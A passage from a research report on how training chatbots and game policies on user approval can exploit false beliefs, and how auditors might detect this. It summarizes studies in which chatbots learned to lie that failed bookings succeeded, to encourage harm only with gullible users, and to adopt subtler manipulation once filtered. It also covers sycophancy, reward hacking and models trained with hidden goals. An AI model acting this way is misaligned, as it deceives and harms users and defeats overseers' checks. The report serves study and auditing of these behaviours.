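Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot trains directly on users' ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and decided on the ratings. The researchers prepared about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

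| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Report success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

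In each round of training, the chatbot held conversations of one or two exchanges and collected ratings. It was then trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations, using a method that needs only single replies marked good or bad, and the updated chatbot was used in the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme, even though new behaviour could arise only through random variation in the replies.

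The booking setting is the closest to this report's subject because the user wrongly believes that asking for a flight has produced a booking. The chatbot's lie that the flight was booked earned approval because of that false belief, since users tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot admitted the error. Williams and colleagues supplied the broken tool but nobody scripted the lie, so this is learned exploitation, except that the users who held the false belief were simulated.

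In those first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy setting with only a small share of such users, whose background notes hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Any difference the chatbot could detect was enough, even if the notes didn't mention gullibility. Similarly, the invented bandit could find susceptible players from a sign such as fast tapping.

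The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove problematic conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering led the chatbot to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and adopt a tactic that was harder to catch, raising doubts about the trip by, for example, mentioning the weather in New York.

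Chatbots that had learned to manipulate users often scored no worse than before on standard public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety data improved their scores without making them much less harmful in the therapy setting.

When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply, so it is poor evidence of intent in Carroll and Chan's sense.

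Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All of these models are now old and weak. The simulated users are a more serious limitation, because the researchers chose how they would respond. In the advice setting, users who went ahead with the harmful action had a good experience and then gave better ratings, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic. They claim that a few real users probably do reward bad replies in a similar way, and that a few are enough for a model to learn the behaviour.

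Two other studies make this more plausible. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* and also found misaligned behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, about five months after Williams and colleagues published their paper, something similar happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind the chatbot, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. The company withdrew the update within days.

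OpenAI later explained that the update had included an additional reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It added that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users rated it well in A/B tests, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Users' approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

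This is the best evidence that optimizing for real users' approval can make a live chatbot more sycophantic. But its effect can't be isolated, because OpenAI changed several things together, including the chatbot's memory, and suspected that the combination was to blame. The evidence also doesn't show that users' false beliefs about cause and effect caused the extra approval, since people can enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant without believing it.

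### Agreement and false hypotheses

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied how an agreeable chatbot affects people who, like the roulette player, have a theory and want to know whether it is right. They gave 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

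Each participant stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot, GPT-5.1, then supplied another three numbers, and the participant guessed and rated again. After three guesses, the results were:

| Numbers the chatbot supplied | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
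| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 supplied by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1, when given no instructions on which numbers to choose, affected people about as much as a chatbot told to confirm their guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Their confidence fell sharply, which was mostly appropriate because most of their guesses were wrong.

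Flattery seems to matter less here than the choice of examples. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about the numbers. In that group, 11.8% of participants found the rule, twice the share with the default chatbot.

Batista and Griffiths explain the result without assuming that people reason badly. Suppose a participant thinks that "goes up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and that only one in a hundred sets of even numbers goes up by two. If the participant assumes the chatbot picks examples at random from those that fit the true rule, then 8-10-12 is a hundred times as likely under "goes up by two", and the participant should become 99% sure of that rule. The reasoning is sound given that assumption, but the chatbot actually picked 8-10-12 because it fitted the participant's guess, so the example is no evidence for the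 rule. Batista and Griffiths prove that one such exchange leaves the average belief across many users unchanged, even though individual users become increasingly certain of whatever they happened to guess.

A chatbot that responded to the roulette player with stories of other winning evenings would have the same effect, even if all the stories were true.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples (8.4% versus 14.1%) was not statistically significant. About 16% of the people who saw random numbers left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. The chatbot also chose all the examples, whereas a real user can propose a test. There was also a real rule to find, so participants who guessed too narrowly had not imagined a pattern in pure chance. Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes of GPT-5.1's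 behaviour. Training on ratings is one, but the model may also have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it.

### Belief spirals

Some users have come to hold bizarre beliefs after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mentions an accountant who became convinced that he was living in a false universe, and reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that in logs of such conversations, chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. Because these logs come from conversations that went wrong, they can't show how common delusional spirals are or whether the flattery caused them.

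Chandra and colleagues tested that causal claim in a simulation. A user starts undecided between a true view and a false one. In each round, the user voices one of them, with a probability that matches their current belief. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the true view and a 40% chance of supporting the false one. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the view the user just voiced, and makes something up if necessary. The user then updates their belief by the laws of probability, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

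Each reported fact changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user becomes 99% sure of the false view after receiving twelve more reports for it than for the true one. Within 100 rounds, half of the users became that sure with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, while almost none did with an impartial one. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users became 99% sure of the false view than when none were.

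Forbidding the chatbot to lie helped but did not solve the problem. In the simulation, both facts support the true view in only 36% of rounds, so a chatbot that may only choose among true facts can still find one that supports the false view in the other 64%. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact 40% of the time.

Warning users helped as well. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to infer how often it was. These users spiralled much less, and they were safest with the most sycophantic chatbots, whose constant agreement made the sycophancy easy to detect. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Chatbots that selected which truths to tell misled these wary users more often than chatbots that made things up, perhaps because selection is harder to detect.

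The simulated users learn about the world only from the chatbot, so the simulation probably exaggerates the danger for a gambler, who also sees the result of each bet. Over 100 cycles, the roulette player has an 84% chance of losing $630 at least once. A chatbot can't hide that loss, but an agreeable one could help the player explain it away, for instance by saying that the system would have worked with one more doubling.

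### Whether agreement changes decisions

Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, summarizes a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and others at Stanford. The researchers gave eleven models about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where most commenters had blamed the writer, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that chatbot more.

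But a chatbot can be sycophantic and still improve people's decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found this with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, including forecasting the stock market and updating beliefs from evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then consulted a chatbot before deciding, and others decided alone.

The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, but participants who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without it. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it, and still pick up useful information.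 An even more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought the two sides together less, but still didn't leave them further apart than they were without a chatbot.

According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the Stanford experiment compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that pushed back, so it could not show whether the sycophantic one was worse than no chatbot. This difference is important for the roulette player, because even an agreeable chatbot might mention the $630 in passing, while a player with nobody to ask might never think of it.

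Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with Hall and Hart's result, but both are consistent with approval rising with agreement up to a point and then falling. Ordinary chatbots may already be near that point. If so, training on approval would keep a chatbot agreeable but wouldn't make it increasingly agreeable. The GPT-4o update went past that point for many users, and their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it.

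None of the 30 tasks involved a theory that participants already held and had staked their own money on. People may discount flattery less readily when it is about a system they are proud of.

### How far persuasion can move people

Persuasion research gives a rough idea of how much a chatbot could change a belief if it tried. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policy. Elite debaters, who had prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, raised agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, talking to a chatbot raised the average gift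 by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

The chatbots' advantage over human debaters seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made 12 and were no more persuasive than the debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

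This means that a chatbot could probably make a convincing case that a betting system works, and that few users would notice which parts were false. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured support for policies and donations, not beliefs about what causes what. Their chatbots were also told to persuade, so the results show that such a system can persuade people, but not what it would learn to do to win their approval. Five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

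Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

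| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change could easily be chance, though the change on the full attitude scale was just large enough to count as statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news items and suggested topics on economics. But people whose conversations offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often and were no more persuaded, so passing remarks seem to have little effect. In a typical conversation, the covert chatbot wrote 54 words about basic income, compared with 212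 for the open one. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This is reassuring about a chatbot that tries to plant a belief nobody asked about. It is much less reassuring about the roulette player, who raises the subject unprompted and wants to discuss it at length. The experiment's chatbot also argued against its users, which made them like it somewhat less, while a sycophantic chatbot takes their side. Velez and colleagues measured political attitudes, so their results don't show how large the effect on a belief about roulette would be. A sycophantic chatbot also only has to leave the player's existing belief in place, rather than change it.

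The harm may therefore be largely that the chatbot fails to correct the user's mistaken belief. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. A conspiracy theory is largely a claim about what caused an event, so this is the closest the persuasion research comes to measuring causal beliefs. Nobody seems to have tried this with gamblers, but if an honest conversation could weaken their faith in a betting system by a similar amount, a chatbot that agreed with them would deprive them of that correction.

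### Countermeasures and current measurements

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback. That would discourage agreement with the roulette player if the player later connected the $630 loss with the chatbot's advice, but a player who blamed bad luck might stay satisfied.

Instructions can also help. Lee reports that in a Georgia Tech simulation, telling a chatbot not to simply agree cut the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. But users would have to want that setting, and Hall and Hart's participants preferred the chatbot that agreed.

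A 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, cited by Batista and Griffiths, found sycophancy in 58% of medical and mathematical cases. In 15% of cases, the model abandoned a correct answer because the user disagreed. Newer models seem somewhat better, or at least no worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or moralizing. Such replies matter because a user who feels lectured may stop listening before the chatbot gets to the arithmetic.

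These tests mostly count how often a model gives in or flatters, but a chatbot can also endorse a useless system because it misjudged the evidence. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gives language models the kind of records that psychologists show to people, in which an outcome is equally likely with or without its supposed cause. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could combine the tests by giving a chatbot the same record of taps and prizes twice, once with a neutral question and once from a user who is sure that the lucky charm works. A chatbot that endorsed the charm only for the believer would be following the user's opinion, while one that endorsed it both times would have made the same mistake as the user.

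## How exploitation of false beliefs could be detected

Suppose an auditor suspects that an online slot game exploits players who think a near miss means a win is coming. The auditor would have to show that the game's policy responds to signs of this belief, that its responses strengthen the belief, and that it earns more reward by doing so. Any of these can be true without the others. The policy might respond to believers by showing them fewer near misses. It might show them more near misses without strengthening their belief. Or it might strengthen the belief but earn no extra reward, because believers play no longer than other players.

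These conditions fit a policy that treats believers differently from other players. A bandit that shows everyone the same misleading display doesn't respond to individual beliefs, and a policy that profits from a belief players already had doesn't have to strengthen it. Both behaviors still count as learned exploitation if optimization produced them. But in every case the auditor has to show that the reward depends on the belief.

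High engagement does not establish that a system is exploiting false beliefs. If players of the invented game go from 10 rounds to 14 after an update, 40% of them may have come to hold a false belief about cause and effect, or the new display may be more fun. The company would count the same number of rounds in either case.

Records of individual choices don't necessarily help either. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for a player who repeatedly picks one of several machines and misreads some of the results. For each machine, the player experiences

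perceived win rate = u × true win rate + v × (1 − true win rate)

where u is the chance of taking a win for a win, and v is the chance of taking a loss for a win. Suppose a machine pays out 25% of the time, and the player recognizes every win but takes a fifth of the losses for wins, perhaps because they come with winning sounds. The perceived rate is 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 40%. A player who read every result correctly, in a game that really paid out at the perceived rates, would make the same choices with the same probabilities, however long both played. In simulations with up to 800 choices per player, even the best possible method identified the biased players no better than a coin toss.

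The proof covers a fixed rate of error, and Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias, the tendency to discount results that contradict one's expectations. The proof also assumes that the observer sees only choices. Anyone who knows that the machine paid out 25% of the time, not 40%, can tell these two players apart. An auditor therefore needs records of the game's outcomes as well as the players' choices.

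### Test accounts and donated data

Researchers don't need a company's help to create test accounts and record what each one receives. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, for 24 days during and after the 2024 American election. They used the language model GPT-4o to simulate 14 characters, each with its own politics, age and education, and to choose which posts to like and which authors to follow.

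Each character had 80 accounts. Twenty kept the character's usual profile. The researchers split the other sixty into three equal groups and changed only the age in one, the apparent gender in another and the location in the third. Because all 80 accounts followed the same instructions, a consistent difference between the groups' feeds would come from X's response to the profile.

These changes made little difference on average across all the characters, but for individual characters, significant differences appeared about twice as often as chance would produce, and not always in the same direction. An audit of near misses could have the same problem, because a game that showed more of them to believers and fewer to everyone else might look normal on average.

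Testing whether a game responds to players' beliefs is harder than testing whether it responds to their age. A researcher can change the age in a test account's profile without changing the account's behaviour, but profiles don't record whether a player thinks near misses predict wins. The game can infer that belief only from what the player does, so the researcher has to make the test accounts behave differently. The researcher then has to rule out that the game is responding to some other difference between the accounts, such as how much they spend.

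If a platform links test accounts, activity on one can also affect the results from others. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, ran each test account in an isolated browser and used it only once. Morosini's accounts had to pause between actions as a person would, to reduce the risk of suspension. Test accounts in an online casino would also need real money and would probably have to pass identity checks.

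A policy that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone publishes the results of an audit. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, researchers spent about nine person-months over five months repeating earlier audits. They recommend automated audits that run continuously on several platforms instead of single tests.

Test accounts hold no beliefs, so data donated by real users can give an auditor better evidence that a display strengthens a belief. *AutoLike* (2025) mentions a study by Zannettou and colleagues in which 347 TikTok users donated records of their app use, including how often they liked videos and how much of each video they watched. Slot players could similarly donate their playing histories and answer questions about what they think near misses mean.

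If players who held the false belief turned out to have seen more near misses, the game might have responded to their belief, or the near misses might have created it. Asking the same people about their beliefs every few weeks would help establish which came first. The participants would still be volunteers, and people who suspect a game of cheating may be especially keen to volunteer.

### Comparing displays with chance

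An auditor can use a company's logs to check whether its displays match what chance would produce. In the earlier loot box example, an honestly filled reel stops next to a rare item in about 2% of openings. The auditor would expect about 200 near misses in 10,000 losing openings, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 230. If the logs contained 300, the reel must have favoured rare items.

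That would not show that a learning system was responsible, since a designer could have filled the reel that way for everyone. A better test is whether the displays depend on what the player has just done. With fixed odds and a fixed reel, a near miss is no more likely after a player hesitates than at any other time. If near misses made up 2% of losses overall but 6% of losses after long pauses, the display would depend on the player's behaviour.

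Some games have rules that openly create such a link. A pity counter depends on past failures, and a player who bets on more lines may see more near misses because each line is another chance for one. The auditor should therefore compare losses in the same game, with the same bet and the same number of previous failures.

A useful log would also record which version of the policy was running, which displays it could have chosen, and the probability it gave each one. Without a record of the alternatives, an auditor can't tell whether the policy selected the misleading display over others or had no other display available.

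### Attractor Inversion

If the manipulation lies in the timing of rewards, the displays may all look honest. George and colleagues propose detecting this with their very small neural networks fitted to people's choices (*Attractor Inversion*, ICML 2026).

The method builds on work by Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. Networks that summarized the past in just one to four numbers often predicted the choices of people and animals better than standard psychological models did. Such networks are also small enough for researchers to see how they work. For a choice between two squares, the preference is

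L = log(probability of choosing the left square ÷ probability of choosing the right)

When L is zero, the user is indifferent. Each click and its result move L up or down. If the same event keeps happening, such as clicking left and getting nothing, L usually approaches a value at which it stops changing, called a *fixed point*. A stable fixed point is also an *attractor*.

In a simplified, invented version, each unrewarded click on the left changes the preference like this:

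new L = 0.8 × old L + c

The fixed point is then c ÷ 0.2. With c = −0.048 it is −0.24, the value George and colleagues found in ordinary sessions. With c = 0.222 it is +1.11, their value for sessions with an adversary. Suppose two people, one with each value of c, both start at L = 2, an 88% chance of clicking left, and then click left ten times without a reward. The person with the lower c then has a 50% chance of clicking left again. The person with the higher c still has a 77% chance, and this persistence without reward is the warning sign.

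George and colleagues suggest that an auditor fit a network to each user's log, find the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose fixed point has drifted outside the normal range. The conference site has two versions of the abstract. One describes a change in the "entire attractor landscape", but the other reports that, in the task with two squares, the response to missing rewards changed significantly and the response to rewards did not (p = 0.396).

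The narrower result makes sense, because the adversary in the 2020 experiments kept people on the target with only occasional rewards. But rare rewards may also make people persist when nothing is exploiting them, because they learn that a run of failures means little. This could be why players with the less generous slot machine persisted for longer in the experiment by James and colleagues. An honest game with rare prizes could therefore trigger the alarm. To avoid this, the normal range should come from people who received rewards just as rarely, but at times that didn't depend on their choices.

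Neither abstract identifies the source of the data. Both tasks, and the type of larger network that the small ones replaced, match the 2020 experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues, who made their data public. If George and colleagues used those data, different people took part in the ordinary and adversarial sessions, and the shift from −0.24 to +1.11 would be a difference between two groups rather than a change within individuals.

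It is also unclear what "baseline" means in the claim that a person's baseline predicts their susceptibility (r = −0.60), because the people who faced the adversary had no ordinary session on record. The researchers may have fitted networks to the ordinary players and simulated what the adversary would have done to them. If so, the prediction is about simulated people.

Part of the correlation between baseline preference and susceptibility may follow from how susceptibility is defined. The abstracts give a slope of −0.86, so susceptibility falls by 0.86 for each extra unit of baseline preference. If susceptibility means how far a person's fixed point moved, an adversary that brought everyone to about the same place would produce a slope of about −1, because people who started lower would move further. The baseline would then predict who moves most, but not who ends up most attached to the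 target. Researchers could test whether it also predicts the latter by correlating the baseline with people's final preference.

George and colleagues report no test on a commercial product. Real products offer far more than two options, and people's goals change from day to day. The method also needs a lot of data. Ji-An and colleagues found that small networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices per individual to beat simpler models. In one task with mice, they reduced this to about 350 by training a large network on data from all the animals, then training the small ones to imitate it. A game with frequent choices collects that many from a player in a few evenings, but a shop or booking site may never do so.

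People also differ a great deal without any manipulation. *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2024) fitted networks to 641 people choosing between two slot machines and found widely varying fixed points. An auditor who flagged the most extreme 5% of ordinary users would raise 50,000 false alarms in an honest game with a million players. It would be safer to give a random half of the players an update and compare the average fixed points of the two halves. Even a real difference between the halves would show only that the rewards had changed how people choose, which can happen through habit as well as belief.

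### Neutral feedback and questions about belief

With a company's cooperation, an auditor can change the display and ask players what they believe. Half the players would see near misses as usual, while the other half would see ordinary losses instead, with the same odds, prizes and speed. If more players in the first group then said that near misses predict wins, the display would have created or strengthened that belief.

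To find out whether the belief makes people play longer, the auditor could also explain to a random half of each group that near misses mean nothing. The average number of rounds might be:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary losses | 10 | 10 |
| Near misses | 14 | 11 |

In this invented result, the explanation removes three of the four extra rounds. It doesn't shorten play among people who saw no near misses, so it hasn't simply discouraged people from playing. The remaining extra round might come from excitement or from players who didn't absorb the explanation. If play had stayed at 14 rounds even though players accepted the explanation, the near misses would have prolonged play in some way that didn't depend on the belief.

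Researchers already measure belief and behaviour separately when they test chatbots for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured whether people changed their minds and whether they would sign a petition or donate money, and compared both results with those of people who had not used AI. It also counted eight kinds of manipulative cue in the chatbot's replies. In the *AI Watchdog* (2026) experiment, each participant saw 28 chatbot replies, ten of which used a scripted manipulative tactic. The researchers recorded whether participants noticed the tactics and whether they followed the recommendations anyway.

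Measuring the belief is difficult. The auditor could ask players how many of the next 100 spins they expect to win after a near miss, and how many after an ordinary loss. The difference between the two answers is the contingency they believe in. Players who are guessing can err in either direction. The question may also suggest to players that near misses matter. Asking each player only once, after the session, would keep the question from affecting their play, but some may have dropped the belief by then, as Chu and colleagues suspected their stop-button players had.

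Biechy and colleagues consider a test in which the observer makes one option fail again and again. The test doesn't rely on what people say. An unbiased user soon gives up the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and stays with it. In simulations, this separated the two types after 16 rounds if the observer also dictated the choices, and after 27 if users chose freely.

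The test does not detect every kind of bias. If a user overlooks some wins but never mistakes a loss for a win, forcing failures will not expose the bias. Biechy and colleagues also say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use, and that fabricated outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Replacing near misses with ordinary losses is gentler, because players still win exactly what they would have won otherwise.

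### Paired simulated players

An auditor who gets a copy of the policy can test it directly. The company would switch off learning in the copy so that the test doesn't alter it. The auditor would then connect it to two simulated players who play the same game at the same hours, with the same average stake and speed, and get identical wins and losses.

The "believer" raises the stake and starts the next spin sooner after each near miss. The other player does both just as often, but at moments unrelated to near misses. Suppose the policy shows near misses in 30% of the believer's losses and 12% of the other player's. With the usual standards for an A/B test (5% and 80%), the number of losses needed from each player is about

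7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.30 − 0.12)² = 77

The figure 7.85 comes from the two standards, and the terms in brackets measure how much the results vary by chance.

This assumes that the losses are independent. But a policy may act similarly each time it deals with the same account, so that losses from that account resemble each other. If these losses have a correlation of 0.2 and each account supplies 50 of them, the auditor needs 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 times as many losses. That comes to about 830 losses, or 17 accounts of each kind, which is close to the 20 in each of Morosini's groups.

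Detecting a smaller difference takes much more data. To tell 14% from 12%, the auditor would need about 4,400 separate losses from each player or, with the same correlation, about 960 accounts of each kind. An auditor with a copy of the policy can simulate that many accounts, but running them on a live service would be slow and expensive.

An auditor who tests twenty features, such as sounds, pauses and bonus offers, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the policy treats both players alike. Lowering the false alarm rate for each feature from 5% to 0.25% reduces that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of losses needed in the main example from 77 to about 146.

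The gap between 30% and 12% could have an innocent explanation. The near-miss animation might be shorter, and the policy might pick it for anyone who has just started a spin quickly. To check this, the auditor could add a third simulated player who speeds up after ordinary losses instead of near misses. If that player also got near misses in 30% of losses, the policy would be responding to fast play rather than to a sign of the belief.

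The gap could also arise because the policy is removing near misses for the other player, so the auditor has to run the game without personalization as well. If near misses then appear in 12% of losses, the policy is adding them for the believer. If they appear in 30%, the policy is removing them for the other player, perhaps because they annoy people who don't respond to them.

Real people may behave like the simulated believer without sharing the belief, as players in general did in the experiment by Palmer and colleagues. A policy that detects this behaviour may therefore be exploiting excitement rather than a false belief. The auditor would have to find real players who behave this way and ask them whether they expect to win.

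The test also depends on how well the simulated players imitate people. *CoSimRec* (2026), a test environment for recommender systems, treats what a system shows its simulated users as stronger evidence than how those users respond, because the researchers wrote the rules for the responses. Similarly, the simulation can directly measure the share of near misses that the policy shows, but whether the believer then plays longer depends on what the programmer assumed.

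The remaining evidence would have to come from experiments on people. Researchers could show some volunteers near misses in 30% of losses and others in 12%, then compare their beliefs. The company could limit near misses to 12% of losses for a random half of the players who behave like believers, and see whether its revenue from them falls.

An auditor could run the same test on earlier versions of the policy to find out whether the system discovered the tactic by itself. If the first version treated both players alike, and the gap grew during training while the rules and available displays stayed the same, optimization produced the gap. A gap present from the start would suggest that a designer introduced it.

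### Looking inside the model

A neural network policy turns each player's history into a set of internal numbers. Auditors could train a simple classifier on these numbers to test whether it can predict which players said that near misses lead to wins. If the classifier succeeds, the network holds information about the belief or something correlated with it.

That doesn't show that the policy uses the information. A network that predicts spending may pick up facts about players that don't affect what it displays. A stronger test is to change the internal numbers so that the classifier classifies a non-believer as a believer, and leave the rest of the history unchanged. If the share of near misses then rose from 12% towards 30%, the policy would be using the information.

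Researchers already study behaviour and internal activity together in other learning systems. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* does this for simulated animals that learn to search for food and avoid predators, and argues that comparing reward curves is not enough to understand what such agents have learned.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a blind test in which four teams investigated a chatbot that had been deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit flaws in the models that score replies during training, which is closely related to telling users what they want to hear. The teams searched the chatbot's training data, examined its internal workings and tested its behaviour. Anthropic later built a similar model, and attempts to expose it from the outside failed. Conversations with a chatbot may therefore not be enough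 to reveal what goal it has learned.

A bandit that stores only a running average for each display has nothing of this kind to inspect. The auditor would have to look at the displays themselves and ask why one earned more than another.

### Detectors for reward hacking

AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system raises its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Several recent methods are meant to catch this during training.

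Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately induced reward hacking. They trained a small language model on scores from another model, adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever a reply had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They also kept the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged. They counted hacking as having started once both the gap between the scores and the share of high-scoring replies with the feature had passed set thresholds. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, beginning between training steps 68 and 478.

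The same comparison would work for the invented game if one knew what informed players would spend. When the policy uses the misleading display in half of all sessions, revenue averages 60 cents per player, while informed players would bring in 50. When it uses the display in 95% of sessions, revenue rises to 69 cents and the informed figure stays at 50, so the gap grows from 10 cents to 19. But a company doesn't have the informed figure unless it keeps a group of players who know the odds and measures how they play.

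A detector for reward hacking flags reward that the designers didn't intend. If the designers wanted revenue and the system raised it by exploiting players' false beliefs, a detector built to protect the company's goal wouldn't flag it. To catch this exploitation, the detector would have to measure success by something that players would endorse.

Wang's team found that hacking began sooner when the irrelevant feature tended to appear in good replies, perhaps because training had already reinforced the two together. The same probably applies to misleading displays. One that is also fast and entertaining might spread early, and its extra revenue would look like an ordinary improvement.

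Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking, using only the inputs, the replies and their scores. This approach suits chatbots, because an agent could read the replies and notice that more and more of them endorse betting systems. It would be much less useful for a log that contains only display numbers and minutes.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two systems against each other. A "hacker" looks for replies that earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring model, while an "auditor" learns to recognize them from the scoring model's internal numbers. During the chatbot's own training, the auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious replies. In the simplest version,

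adjusted reward = score × probability that the reply is genuine

In the roulette example, agreeing with the player scored 0.8 and correcting them scored 0.6. If the auditor put the chance of being genuine at 30% for agreement and 90% for correction, multiplying each score by its chance would give adjusted rewards of 0.24 and 0.54, so training would favour the correction.

Ordinary training raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of sycophancy from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the auditor, the rate was 36.4%, and the model's helpfulness score was almost as high as after ordinary training (78.6 compared with 79.2). A hacker trained only to cheat on programming tasks also became more sycophantic, and an auditor trained in one area helped in others.

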